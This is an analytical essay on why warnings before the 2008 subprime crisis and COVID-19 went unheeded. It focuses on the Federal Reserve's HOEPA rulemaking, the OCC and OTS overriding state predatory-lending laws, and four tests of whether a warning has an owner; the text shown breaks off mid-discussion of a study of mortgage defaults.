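# Unowned warnings before the 2008 and COVID-19 crises, and who should own AI warnings

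## What it means for a warning to have an owner

A warning is a statement, finding or measurement that a serious harm is more likely than current policy assumes. Its owner is a named body or official who receives it, has the power and means to act on it, must answer it by a set date, and can be held to account for the answer. Many warnings have no owner. Before two American disasters, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, people had described the risks in writing, but the bodies that wrote or read about those risks did not prevent the harm. Both disasters raise the question of how much it matters whether a warning has an owner. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, where developers, government testers and outside researchers issue warnings.

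There is fairly good evidence that people saw something coming in both cases. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, listed the signs in its conclusions of January 2011: a surge in risky home lending, house prices that could not keep rising as they had, and widespread reports of predatory loans. The Commission concluded that those in charge had "ignored or discounted" these signs and that the crisis was avoidable. But its four Republican members disputed the conclusions of their six Democratic colleagues and issued two sets of their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*.

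In January 2019, a year before COVID-19 reached the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019) told the Senate in a written statement that the country and the world would remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or other large outbreak, which could kill on a massive scale and badly damage the world economy. That August, the federal health department, HHS, rehearsed a flu pandemic with states and hospitals. Its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the gaps the exercise revealed.

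None of these documents predicted what happened. The intelligence statement gave no date and named no virus. The Commission found that, before the financial crisis, senior officials had debated whether there was a housing bubble but had not recognised that its bursting could threaten the entire financial system. So it is unclear how much a reader of the warnings could have known.

### Subprime loans and pandemic exercises

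A subprime mortgage is a home loan, usually at a higher interest rate, to a borrower with a weak credit record, and lenders used to turn many such borrowers away. *Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, John Duca's 2013 essay on the Federal Reserve's history website, explains that in the early 2000s lenders began to fund these loans by pooling them and selling investors securities backed by the pools. The safer securities looked low-risk, partly because other securities would absorb any losses first. Rising house prices hid the weakness of the loans, since a borrower who could not pay could sell the house at a gain or borrow more against it. When prices peaked, both became harder to do. Losses rose, the large subprime lender New Century filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, the market for the securities collapsed, and lenders stopped making the loans. With fewer buyers, house prices fell further. By then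 large financial firms held large amounts of these securities, and many had bought them with short-term debt, some of which they had to renew every night. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the insurer AIG came close to failing, and the credit markets seized up. By the time the Commission reported, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

In a pandemic exercise, officials rehearse their response to an invented outbreak. The federal scheme for emergency exercises has seven types, some based on discussion and others on operations, according to CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through who would do what, which can take as little as ninety minutes. A functional exercise is more demanding because managers make decisions in real time while controllers introduce new events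 from a prepared list. Participants usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment, according to the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*, and a separate team can play the states, agencies and companies that are absent. Evaluators record what goes wrong. Under the programme run by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, the organisers then write an after-action report and improvement plan, which sets out strengths, faults and corrective actions. The faults found in the exercise are the warning, whereas the 586,000 American deaths in the 2019 scenario were a forecast within the story that players had to deal with, not a prediction about the real world.

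### Five steps from a warning to an action

For a warning to prevent anything, five things have to be in place.

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. Someone tells a person or body that might deal with it.
3. Someone has the power to act.
4. Someone decides whether to act.
5. Someone carries the decision out.

People can notice only part of a problem. Duca pointed out that many measures of loan quality used during the boom were based on prime mortgages, the ordinary loans to borrowers with good records, so an analyst could follow the usual measures and miss the trouble in the new products. An official can also see one danger clearly and overlook a larger one, such as by knowing that lenders are cheating borrowers without realizing that the banking system is at risk.

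What counts as telling someone is harder to define than it seems. The intelligence office did tell the Senate about pandemics, but in one sentence, on the same page as items about falling metals prices and Venezuelan oil production. The passage on health did not assign anyone a task. A senator who read it closely would have learned that the country was vulnerable, but not whose job it was to reduce that vulnerability.

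Unlike the other steps, which are events, the third is a condition set before the warning arrives. A body's power to act depends on existing laws and budgets, which legislators often settled years earlier with some other problem in mind. A clear warning can reach a diligent official who has no authority to do anything with it except pass it on.

An agency may also decide to act but be delayed in doing so, for instance when it resolves to buy equipment and then has to wait for the money. But it is more troublesome to confuse a decision not to act with no decision at all. An official who studies a warning, finds it weak and rejects it has completed the fourth step, while one who sets it aside without deciding has not. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart unless a rule requires the recipient to reply. The distance between a warning and the recipient's action on it is called the warning-response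 gap, and its length alone does not show whether the official rejected the warning or never made a decision.

### Four tests of an owner

The definition of an owner contains four tests, and a warning can pass some and fail others.

A warning has an owner only if it has a named recipient. Addressing it to "the regulators" or "the government" is not enough, because no single person in either has reason to think the warning is for them. The recipient must have the legal authority, money, staff and access to the facts needed to act. A rule must require the recipient to act or give reasons for not acting by a set date. Somebody else must be able to examine the answer, and the recipient must face consequences if it is bad or missing.

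The owner of a warning must answer it but may decline to act on it. Many warnings are wrong, and if every warning compelled action, anyone could direct an agency's spending by writing one.

When a fire alarm rings in a building shared by four firms, it hardly needs an owner, because everyone inside knows what the noise means and can leave without asking anyone. But suppose a yellow light on the alarm panel in the lobby shows that the stairwell smoke detector has stopped working. Everyone who crosses the lobby sees the light. The receptionist assumes that the panel reports its own faults to the landlord. One tenant emails the other three. The tenants aren't allowed to open the panel. The landlord is, but lives in another city and has heard nothing about the fault. After a month, forty people know about the light, but the detector still doesn't work.

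This warning fails all four tests. The email went to whoever was in the sender's address book. The only person with the key does not know about the fault. No lease sets a deadline for a reply. If the stairwell filled with smoke, each firm could truthfully point to the other three and to the landlord.

Suppose the landlord now hires a building manager, who becomes the owner of the yellow light. Her contract names her as the person who receives every fault report, and it gives her the key and a repair budget. Within two days of a report, she must fix the fault or write down why it can wait. A fire inspector reads her log each quarter, and she can lose the contract over what is in it.

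She may still get it wrong. She might write that the light comes from loose wiring and the detector is fine, and be mistaken. Or she might be right, but only after paying for two pointless visits from an electrician. Ownership guarantees that somebody with a key looks at the problem, and that the inspector can later find out who looked and what she concluded. It does not guarantee good judgment, so evidence that an unowned warning went unanswered does not by itself show that an owner would have prevented the harm.

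### Three ways the path can break

Even when someone has noticed a danger and told others about it, the path can break in three ways.

There may be nobody with enough power to act. In the shared building, this happens if each lease covers one floor and no document mentions the stairwell, so no party controls the broken detector there.

Several bodies may have to agree before anyone can act on a warning, and the problem can then go unfixed even if none of them refuses to fix it. Suppose two landlords must both approve any repair to a detector whose warning light is on. Both want it fixed, but they disagree over the contractor and then over how to split the bill, so the light stays on all winter.

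Or one body may have the power and not use it, as when the manager has the key and the budget and needs no one's consent, but leaves the light on.

Responsibility is divided when power is so scattered that nobody has enough of it to act, or when several bodies must agree and none is answerable alone, but not when a single body could have acted by itself and did not. Accounts of disasters tend to confuse these cases because the visible result is the same in each, with many people informed and nobody acting. The cases need different remedies. When power is scattered, someone needs to be given more authority. When agreement stalls, the bodies need a deadline or someone who can break the tie. When a body didn't use the power it had, more authority won't help, and the remedy depends on why it held back. It may have disagreed with the warning, doubted the evidence, or feared the consequences of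 a false alarm.

A body that had the power to act on a warning but didn't use it was not the warning's owner if no rule required it to reply and nobody could hold it to account. A warning can therefore lack an owner even when responsibility isn't split between bodies.

The record of a case usually helps to separate the possible explanations for inaction. Statutes show who could have acted alone. Drafts and minutes show whether bodies that needed each other's consent were still arguing over a text while the danger grew. If a body received a proposal to use a power it undoubtedly had, and declined, it is hard to blame the number of other bodies involved. The Commission strongly favoured this last explanation for 2008. It rejected the view that regulators had lacked the power to protect the financial system, and its prime example was the Federal Reserve, which could have set standards for mortgage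 lending and did not. It added that where regulators did lack authority, they could have sought it. This makes the explanations somewhat harder to separate, since a body that lacks a power and never asks for it has also made a choice. Because the Commission's own members were split, its verdict is better treated as a claim to check against the record than as settled.

### The American bodies in the two cases

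GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2009), from the audit office of Congress, described US financial oversight as a patchwork, developed over 150 years and shared by almost a dozen federal regulators and the states. GAO had identified the need to examine that structure as early as 1994. A regulator's authority usually depends on a firm's type of charter rather than its activity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) explains, so two firms making the same mortgage loan can answer to different regulators under different rules. Firms also had some choice of charter, which the Commission believed led to a race towards the weakest supervisor.

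Before 2011, five federal regulators oversaw banks and similar institutions, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They come first in this list, followed by the states and then the bodies that matter for pandemics.

- The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the parent companies that own banks, along with those state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System.
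- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks.
- The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings associations, or thrifts, and their parent companies, until Congress abolished it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and, as the U.S. Treasury recorded, handed its functions to other agencies.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System.
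- The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) insures and supervises credit unions, which take deposits and lend much as banks do but belong to their members.
- The states charter banks of their own, supervise them alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and can pass their own lending laws.
- The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the cabinet department for health, and federal plans from 2017 and 2018 made it the lead agency in an influenza pandemic.
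- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, tracks outbreaks and issues health guidance to the states and the public.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the federal response to disasters such as hurricanes, and under the same pandemic plans it coordinates support for the wider response while HHS leads.
- The National Security Council, in the White House, brings the departments together to advise the president and to settle policy that crosses their boundaries.

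The Congressional Research Service describes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as now mainly responsible for the consumer rules that all banks must follow. Congress did not create the bureau until 2010, so nobody could have sent it a warning about subprime loans while lenders were still making them.

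## The Federal Reserve and lenders that were not banks

Many subprime lenders took no deposits and so were not banks. They borrowed from banks and Wall Street firms to make their loans, and often sold the mortgages afterward. CitiFinancial belonged to Citigroup, a bank holding company (a company that owns a bank), while New Century and Ameriquest were independent. The Federal Reserve could write mortgage rules for all three, but it could send examiners only into CitiFinancial, and its authority to check for breaches of consumer law there was debatable. Accounts of the Fed's part in the crisis, including some by its former chairman Alan Greenspan, tend not to distinguish clearly between writing rules and examining lenders.

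### Who could write the rules and who could check

The most important rule-writing power came from the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA). *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes how the law worked. Part of it covered a narrow class of very expensive loans, mainly refinancings and home equity loans. A loan fell into this class if its interest rate was more than 10 percentage points above the rate on a Treasury security of similar length, or if its fees exceeded the greater of 8% of the loan or $400. With Treasuries paying 5%, a lender could charge 15% and stay outside this class if the fees were low enough. Lenders making loans within the class could not ignore whether the borrower was able to repay.

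HOEPA also gave the Federal Reserve Board a much broader instruction, that it "shall prohibit" mortgage practices it finds to be unfair, deceptive or designed to evade the act. The instruction covered loans to buy a home as well as refinancings, and applied to both banks and nonbanks. The Senate committee that wrote the accompanying report expected lenders to invent new abuses, and intended the Fed to examine complaints and use the law to protect borrowers.

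Congress had divided the job of checking on lenders among many agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Subprime Lending*, a chapter of its final report, describes an arrangement that came to roughly this:

| Kind of lender | Did the Fed's mortgage rules apply? | Who could check on it? |
|---|---|---|
| State banks in the Federal Reserve System | Yes | The Fed and the state |
| Other state banks | Yes | The FDIC and the state |
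| National banks | Yes | The OCC |
| Thrifts | Yes | The OTS or the state |
| Nonbank subsidiaries of bank holding companies | Yes | The Fed, as the parent's supervisor, and the Federal Trade Commission |
| Independent nonbank lenders | Yes | The Federal Trade Commission and state regulators |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across much of the economy, had explicit authority over nonbank lenders. It brought some cases, but Henry Cisneros, a former housing secretary, told the inquiry that the agency lacked the staff to go looking for mortgage problems.

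Fed officials had argued for years about whether they should enforce consumer rules on nonbank lenders too, though nobody seems to have doubted the Fed's power to write those rules. Glenn Loney, a former deputy director of the Fed's consumer division, said they worried about taking over a job that Congress had given to the FTC. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banks, securities firms and insurers combine, added to the doubt about enforcement. The act allowed the Fed to examine a nonbank subsidiary only for compliance with laws that the Fed had specific jurisdiction to enforce against that company, and the consumer laws did not explicitly grant such jurisdiction.

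### The nonbank share of subprime lending

Nonbank lenders issued most subprime mortgages, according to the Associated Press report *Greenspan defends record at financial crisis probe* (Wagner, 2010). Sheila Bair, who headed the FDIC during the crisis, also told the Commission that "the lion's share" of the lending began outside the banks. Neither statement separates subsidiaries of bank holding companies from independent lenders, and that split determines how much of the market Fed examiners could have reached.

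In the 1990s most subprime finance companies were independent, and only a few, such as CitiFinancial, belonged to a bank holding company. Then big banks began buying them. Citigroup bought Associates First Capital, the second-largest subprime lender, in 2000, and HSBC later bought Household Finance. The chapter *Credit Expansion* in the Commission's final report notes that large banks and thrifts almost always kept their subprime operations in nonbank subsidiaries. So the part of the market that the Fed could examine was growing during the years when it mostly did not send examiners. But Wall Street firms also bought lenders (Lehman Brothers alone bought six), and the Fed still could not examine those lenders, or New Century and Ameriquest.

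The whole subprime market was small when the first warnings arrived. Greenspan told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that subprime loans made up less than 2.5% of outstanding home mortgages in 2000 (*Official Transcript Commission Hearing*, 2010). By the Commission's figures, lenders made $600 billion of subprime loans in 2006, or 23.5% of all new mortgage lending.

### The 1998 policy and its critics

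HOEPA required the Fed to hold public hearings, and the Fed held the first set about two years after the law took effect. Consumer advocates described abuses by home equity lenders. The Fed and HUD, the housing department, then wrote a joint report. While preparing the draft, Fed staff told a Board committee that the report would discuss options without recommending any, given the Board's "traditional reluctance to support substantive limitations on market behavior". But the two agencies eventually asked Congress to ban certain balloon payments, which are large sums due at the end of a loan, and insurance premiums collected in one lump at the start. Congress did nothing, though the Fed could have used its own power to ban any such practice that it judged unfair.

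In January 1998 the Federal Reserve Board adopted a formal policy on the nonbank subsidiaries of bank holding companies. The Fed would neither routinely examine them for compliance with consumer law nor investigate consumer complaints about them. According to the Board, the policy only put existing practice in writing.

The decision on complaints matters at least as much as the one on examinations. A borrower's complaint is a small warning, and the senators behind HOEPA had expected the Fed to study complaints to spot new abuses. But the Fed decided not to investigate complaints about a group of companies that it supervised through their parent companies. GAO later criticised the policy for creating a "lack of regulatory oversight", but the Fed kept it.

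In 2000 HUD and the Treasury convened a task force on predatory lending, which held hearings in five cities. It found patterns of abuse in which lenders refinanced the same borrower repeatedly to collect fees, forged signatures, and falsified incomes and appraisals. They often targeted elderly people, minorities and borrowers with little education. The task force wanted better disclosure, stronger enforcement and new laws, but it also worried that tight limits would keep some borrowers from owning a home. Gary Gensler, who worked on the report at the Treasury, recalled that Congress had little interest in its recommendations.

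### Gramlich's proposal and the 2001 rule

The Fed held a second round of HOEPA hearings in 2000. Afterwards, its staff proposed banning lenders from making any mortgage, high-cost or not, based solely on the value of the house and without regard to whether the borrower could repay. The staff thought this would mainly affect lenders who asked for no documents. They also proposed a ban on deceptive advertising, misrepresentation of loan terms and having borrowers sign blank forms, and suggested a pilot programme to examine the nonbank subsidiaries that the 1998 policy had left alone.

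Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor who chaired the Board's consumer subcommittee, supported the examinations. He also favoured supervising all subprime lenders, though he accepted that Congress would have to pass a law before the Fed could supervise the independents. He compared the mortgage business without such supervision to a city that outlaws murder but has no police on the streets. Gramlich later told the Wall Street Journal that he had privately urged Greenspan to clamp down on predatory lending. "He was opposed to it, so I did not really pursue it," he said.

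Gramlich himself gave this account years later, and two other people support it. Bair, then at the Treasury, said Gramlich had made clear to her that nothing would come of trying the Fed. Sandra Braunstein, of the Fed's consumer division, said he had told the staff that Greenspan was not interested in more regulation. Both learned this from Gramlich, so their accounts are better evidence of what he believed at the time than of what Greenspan told him. Braunstein's own explanation for the stalled pilot was that Greenspan and other officials feared examinations would put the subsidiaries at a disadvantage against independent lenders, which the Fed could not examine.

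Gramlich and Bair also tried to persuade lenders to adopt a voluntary code. Bair recalled that some lenders were willing, but the Wall Street firms that packaged the loans feared liability if they fell short of the code, and the effort failed.

Fed officials rejected the staff's proposed rules. Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, explained that officials had feared a broad rule would stop acceptable loans and a detailed one would be easy to evade. In December 2001, the Board adopted narrower rules. These lowered the interest-rate trigger for first mortgages from 10 percentage points above Treasuries to 8, counted the cost of optional credit insurance towards the fee trigger, and banned repeated refinancing of high-cost loans.

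Fed economists had expected the lower interest-rate trigger to raise HOEPA's coverage from 9% of subprime first mortgages to 26%, and the insurance change to raise it to 38%. HOEPA ended up covering only about 1% of subprime loans. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the forecast was for first mortgages alone, but that cannot explain so wide a gap. The Commission's staff attributed it partly to lenders changing their terms. Alvarez had been right that lenders would get round a detailed rule, and the one the Board adopted was easy to get round. With Treasuries at 5%, for instance, a first mortgage at 12.9% escaped the new interest-rate trigger, and a lender could drop the insurance that would have pushed up the loan's fees.

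### Guidance, a fine and the rule of 2008

For the next six years the Fed banned no further unfair or deceptive mortgage practices. In 2002 it did require lenders to report prices on higher-priced loans and extended reporting by independent mortgage companies, so it was collecting more information about the market without restraining it.

In March 2004 the Fed and the FDIC sent state-chartered banks guidance on how to avoid unfair or deceptive practices. The guidance described what examiners would look for but, unlike a rule, was not binding. It also did not cover nonbank lenders.

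The same year, the Fed fined Citigroup $70 million over CitiFinancial's lending. The New York Fed accused CitiFinancial of turning unsecured personal loans into loans against people's homes without properly checking that they could repay, and of obstructing the investigation. The case shows that the Fed could act against a nonbank subsidiary when it chose to, despite the legal doubts. It also shows the weakness of relying on occasional investigations. The New York Fed began this one because Citigroup wanted to buy another bank, and much of the lending was several years old by the time of the fine.

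In July 2007, under Greenspan's successor Ben Bernanke, the Fed began routine checks with a pilot it ran with the OTS, the FTC and state regulators. In September 2009 it announced that it would routinely supervise nonbank subsidiaries for consumer compliance. The Fed dropped its 1998 policy almost a year before the Dodd-Frank Act overhauled financial law, so it did not need the act to make that change.

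In July 2008 the Fed issued a broad rule under HOEPA for a new category of "higher-priced" mortgages, meant to cover virtually all subprime loans. The rule barred lenders from making these loans without regard to the borrower's ability to repay and required them to verify the income and assets they relied on. It also banned penalties for early repayment on loans whose monthly payment could change in the first four years, and required lenders to set up accounts to collect property tax and insurance on first mortgages. The rule came fourteen years after HOEPA and a year after the subprime market had shut down. Until then, HOEPA's ban on lending without regard to ability to repay had covered only the few loans above its triggers.

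### Greenspan's reasons

Greenspan gave his side to the inquiry in the spring of 2010, first in an interview with its staff and then in public testimony. The record of the interview, *Memorandum for the Record* (Dubas, 2010), is a staff member's paraphrase, so it can be used for his arguments but not for his exact words.

He was puzzled by the charge that the Fed had done nothing. He remembered many meetings on HOEPA and a large consumer staff who knew the subject far better than he did. He had voted for the 1998 policy because he found the arguments for it rational. The Fed had limited examiners, and he thought a partial examination could be worse than none, because a lender would treat it as a seal of approval and customers would trust the lender more than they should.

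The worry about false assurance is serious, and it applies to any inspector who cannot look at everything. But it would also apply to banks, which the Fed examined anyway. The shortage of examiners is a less convincing reason. The Commission pointed out that the Fed funds itself with interest on the bonds it holds and did not have to ask Congress for money. Greenspan replied, in effect, that this made the Board more careful with its budget. But he also recalled that the Board found the funds when it learned of shortages of supervisory staff.

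He told the interviewers that, beyond flagrant cases such as repeated refinancing, it was very hard to define what counts as unfair or deceptive. He also wanted to keep credit available. He said many of the criticised loans were not improper if the borrower met sensible standards, and that they helped more people own homes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2010) reported his argument at the hearing that outlawing all subprime loans made no sense. Few people disagreed. Gail Burks, who ran a fair housing group in Nevada, told the Commission that the need for legitimate subprime loans was beyond debate. But the Fed's staff had proposed that lenders consider whether borrowers could repay their loans, not that subprime loans be outlawed.

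Greenspan preferred law enforcement to regulation for dealing with egregious fraud. The Fed made little use of law enforcement either. In the years leading up to his departure in 2006, it referred three institutions to the Justice Department for fair-lending violations in mortgages.

Greenspan also said that the Fed had lacked authority over the nonbank lenders. The Fed could not examine the independent lenders, but HOEPA let it write rules for them. Rules would also have addressed the fear of an uneven playing field. Examining only the subsidiaries might have put them at a disadvantage, but a rule would have applied to their independent rivals too.

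Critics have blamed the Fed's inaction on Greenspan's faith in free markets. He denied this, telling the Commission that he had no discretion to let his ideology affect his reading of what Congress required, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan defends Fed's handling of subprime mortgage market*. Alvarez, who was still the Fed's general counsel, remembered a general assumption that markets should police themselves unless somebody had already identified a problem, and said low default rates had been reassuring. Part of the explanation may be simpler. Greenspan said, ProPublica reported, that supervision and regulation were "secondary but major" for a central bank whose first job was monetary policy.

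He also testified that regulators forecast badly, so they should write rules that protect people without anyone having to predict the next crisis. He had in mind rules on bank capital and on collateral, the assets pledged to back a trade. But his argument counts against his own record, because it applies equally well to a rule that lenders must check a borrower's income. The Board could have adopted such a rule in 2001 without forecasting house prices.

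### The Commission's verdict and the dissents

The Fed was the prime example, for the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, of a regulator that left its power unused. When it came to setting prudent mortgage standards, the Commission wrote, the Fed was "the one entity empowered to do so and it did not". The documents support this for the power to write rules. Bair made the much larger claim that such standards, applied to both banks and nonbanks, were the "one bullet" that might have prevented the crisis.

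Three of the four dissenters disputed the larger claim. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011) listed ten essential causes, starting with a credit bubble. They argued that savings from China and the oil-producing countries flowed into America and Europe, borrowing became cheap, and investors accepted less and less reward for taking risks. The Federal Reserve's conduct does not easily explain why Britain, Spain and Ireland had housing bubbles too, or why large financial firms failed in several European countries that often had stricter regulators.

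They wrote, however, that high-risk lending by nonbank firms did "tremendous damage" under ineffective regulation, especially by the states, and that federal regulators had also been lenient with banks and thrifts. They thought most of the bad lending was probably legal. If so, prosecuting fraud, as Greenspan preferred, would have missed most of it, and only a change in the rules could have addressed it.

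The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed the 2008 crisis on the government's housing policy in a separate statement. The majority and the other three dissenters thought that policy played a smaller part.

### The four tests of an owner

Congress had told the Federal Reserve Board, by name, to prohibit unfair mortgage practices, so warnings about abusive lending had a designated recipient. Consumer groups also took their concerns to Congress and the other banking agencies, but the Board was the right body to ask for a rule covering every lender.

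The Board had the power to write such a rule without another agency's consent or money from Congress. Its staff had drafted a proposal by 2000.

The Board had no duty to answer, however. HOEPA's instruction that it "shall prohibit" a practice took effect only once the Board itself had found the practice unfair or deceptive, and the law set no deadline for deciding. The law required the Fed to hold hearings, which it did, but not to explain why it had turned down its staff's proposals. A duty to answer would have required the Fed to respond when Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center asked at a Fed meeting how many anecdotes it would take before officials accepted that there was a trend.

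No one held the Board to account in time either. GAO criticised the 1998 policy, but the Board kept it for more than a decade. Greenspan answered detailed questions about it under oath in April 2010, four years after he left the Board.

The warnings lacked an owner in the full sense, but the Fed could have written a broad rule on its own before 2008. It considered doing so and declined, so divided responsibility does not explain why there was no rule. Divided responsibility explains the lack of examinations much better, since several agencies shared that work and none had both clear authority over the independent lenders and enough staff to inspect them. Many states passed their own lending laws, but federal regulators then overrode those laws for the banks and thrifts they supervised.

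### What an earlier rule could have prevented

If the Board had adopted its staff's proposal in 2001, before most of the growth in subprime lending, it would have been illegal for any lender to make a mortgage without considering whether the borrower could repay it. Lenders could avoid the rule that the Board chose by slightly lowering a loan's interest rate, but they could not have avoided the staff's rule this way because it would have covered all mortgages.

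The proposal was weaker than the 2008 rule, though. Outside the high-cost class, a lender could have relied on a borrower's record of past payments instead of documents showing income. The problem also changed after 2000. Greenspan told the Commission that almost 70% of subprime loans then had fixed rates, and he traced the real trouble to the later boom in adjustable-rate loans, many of which started cheap and became expensive after two years. A rule against the abuses people described in 2000, such as forged signatures and repeated refinancing, would have allowed many of those loans. To prevent them, the rule would have had to require lenders to check that borrowers could afford the later payments, which Bair thought it should have done.

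Someone would also have had to enforce the rule, but the FTC had few people to do it and enforcement varied by state. Lenders who were already falsifying incomes might have continued. Fear of lawsuits might have deterred some of them, particularly the Wall Street firms that had balked at a voluntary code for that reason.

No mortgage rule could have dealt with the weakness of the firms that held the loans. According to Hennessey and colleagues, some of the firms that failed had borrowed $34 or more for every dollar of their own money. American mortgage standards would not have stopped the housing bubbles in Europe either. Fewer bad loans would have meant smaller losses, but how much smaller, and whether that would have averted the panic of September 2008, is guesswork. The rule would more clearly have helped borrowers, many of whom lost their homes over loans that a lender who checked their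 income would not have made.

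## State laws on predatory lending and the federal rules that overrode them

While the Federal Reserve was leaving most subprime loans outside its rules, the states began to restrict them. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999. Legislators modelled it on HOEPA's limits for very expensive loans but set the fee trigger considerably lower, so it restricted more loans. *Credit Expansion* describes other parts of the law, which applied to a wider range of loans. These banned repeated refinancing, known as "flipping", and penalties for early repayment on smaller mortgages.

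Georgia's 2002 law also made investors who bought a high-cost loan liable for the borrower's claims against the lender. Rating agencies then refused to rate securities that might contain such loans, and in March 2003 the legislature narrowed this liability.

By the end of 2005, twenty-nine states and the District of Columbia had laws of this type, according to a law professor's testimony to Congress, *Prepared Statement of Patricia A. McCoy* (2009). Some of these laws did very little. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) found that eight states had only copied HOEPA's coverage, which by then applied to virtually no loans. In several cases, legislators aimed to override stricter city ordinances.

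State officials also pursued lenders directly. In 2002, authorities in 44 states reached a settlement of up to $484 million with Household Finance over alleged abuses in its subprime lending. In 2006, Ameriquest agreed to pay $325 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia.

### How preemption worked

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation if Congress has given it the authority, so two banking regulators could exempt the lenders they supervised from the new state laws without a vote in Congress.

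In 1996 the OTS, the thrift regulator, declared that its own rules covered everything about how federal thrifts lend, so state lending laws no longer applied to them. This changed little at first because state mortgage laws were still fairly narrow. But when North Carolina passed its predatory lending law in 1999, federal thrifts were already exempt.

Lenders campaigned hard against the state and city laws because they feared liability, as Engel and McCoy (2012) recount in *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection*. National banks asked their own regulator, the OCC, for the exemption from these laws that thrifts already had. National City, which owned the subprime lender First Franklin, led the effort. In August 2003 the OCC ruled that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries.

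In January 2004 the OCC issued two general rules. One exempted national banks and their operating subsidiaries, which are companies the banks own, from most state laws on mortgage lending, including limits on loan terms and requirements to check that a borrower could repay. The other stopped states from enforcing even the laws that still applied to national banks, such as laws against discrimination in lending. The OCC left state law on contracts, property, debt collection and crime in place, but reserved the right to override more of it later.

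Independent lenders such as New Century were not exempt from the state laws. But some states had written their laws to exempt state-chartered banks to the same extent as federal ones, so in those states the federal rules also exempted banks that neither the OCC nor the OTS supervised.

### The two Supreme Court cases

Wachovia Mortgage, a subsidiary of a national bank, gave up its Michigan registration in 2003, and Linda Watters, the state's commissioner, told the company it could no longer lend there. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against her 5–3. It held that Michigan could not make such a subsidiary register or submit to state inspection, because federal law protected a national bank's mortgage business whether the bank ran it directly or through a subsidiary. The majority relied on the National Bank Act itself and did not decide how much weight the OCC's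 reading of it deserved, although McCoy describes the decision as upholding the OCC's preemption rule. The ruling settled the question for subsidiaries in April 2007, the month New Century filed for bankruptcy.

*Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) concerned the enforcement of state laws against national banks. New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for lending data to find out whether they had discriminated by race, and the OCC and a banking association sued to stop him. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a state attorney general could sue a national bank to enforce any state law that federal law had not displaced, but could not demand the bank's records on his own authority outside a lawsuit. The decision overturned part of the OCC's enforcement rule, but it did not restore the state limits on subprime loans, and it came about two years after the subprime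 market had shut down.

### The OCC's case

The argument for uniform rules was reasonable. A bank that lends under many states' laws has to adapt its loans to each, and it may pass the cost on to borrowers or lend less. The OTS had called state requirements a "hodgepodge" and argued that thrifts could offer cheaper credit without them, while federal consumer laws protected borrowers. The OCC likewise held that only federal law should govern mortgage lending by national banks.

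The OCC also had its own standards. It sent banks advisory letters on abusive lending in 2000 and 2003, and in 2004 it prohibited mortgages to borrowers who could not afford to repay. It otherwise preferred guidelines to binding rules because guidelines were more flexible and its examiners could enforce them during inspections. Independent lenders had no federal bank examiners. McCoy objected that the 2004 prohibition was vague, and that examinations and informal agreements were confidential, so a lax regulator could easily hide how little it was doing.

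The OCC's third argument was that lenders it did not supervise had made most of the bad loans. By its count, national banks made only 10% of subprime loans in 2006. McCoy noted that banks, thrifts and their affiliates made about 54% of higher-priced home loans that year. Both numbers could be right, because hers includes thrifts, state banks and companies belonging to bank holding companies, most of which the OCC did not supervise. Her better objection is that the 10% leaves out Alt-A loans, which national banks made in large numbers. These loans usually went to borrowers with stronger credit records but often required little or no proof of income.

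National City's record doesn't support the OCC's case. Higher-priced subprime loans were 62.6% of the first mortgages that the bank and First Franklin made to home buyers in 2006. The bank then took heavy losses, and in October 2008 it avoided failure only by selling itself to another bank, PNC.

Preemption arguably made responsibility for national banks less divided, since one federal agency, the OCC, now had most of the power over their mortgage lending. In 2006 members of the public protested to the OCC about a "substantial volume" of no-documentation loans at JPMorgan Chase Bank. The OCC had the power to act, but it rejected the protests on the grounds that the bank had adequate checks in place. Preemption in 2004 had mostly stopped states from applying their own laws to national banks, so a mistake by the OCC was much harder for anyone else to correct.

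### Measuring the effect of preemption

From 2004 to 2007, national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9% to 20% in the states whose stricter laws had previously bound them, a bigger rise than elsewhere, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing national banks ignore state lending laws encouraged risky lending*. The Center campaigns against predatory lending. Its figures also partly reflect the collapse of independent lenders in 2007, which would have raised the banks' share even if they had made no more loans. That collapse does not explain why the share rose more in these states.

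Ding and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the 2004 rule on defaults. They studied about 1.1 million 30-year mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and sold into private securities. They counted a loan as seriously delinquent if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They adjusted for factors including credit scores, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, local house prices and unemployment.

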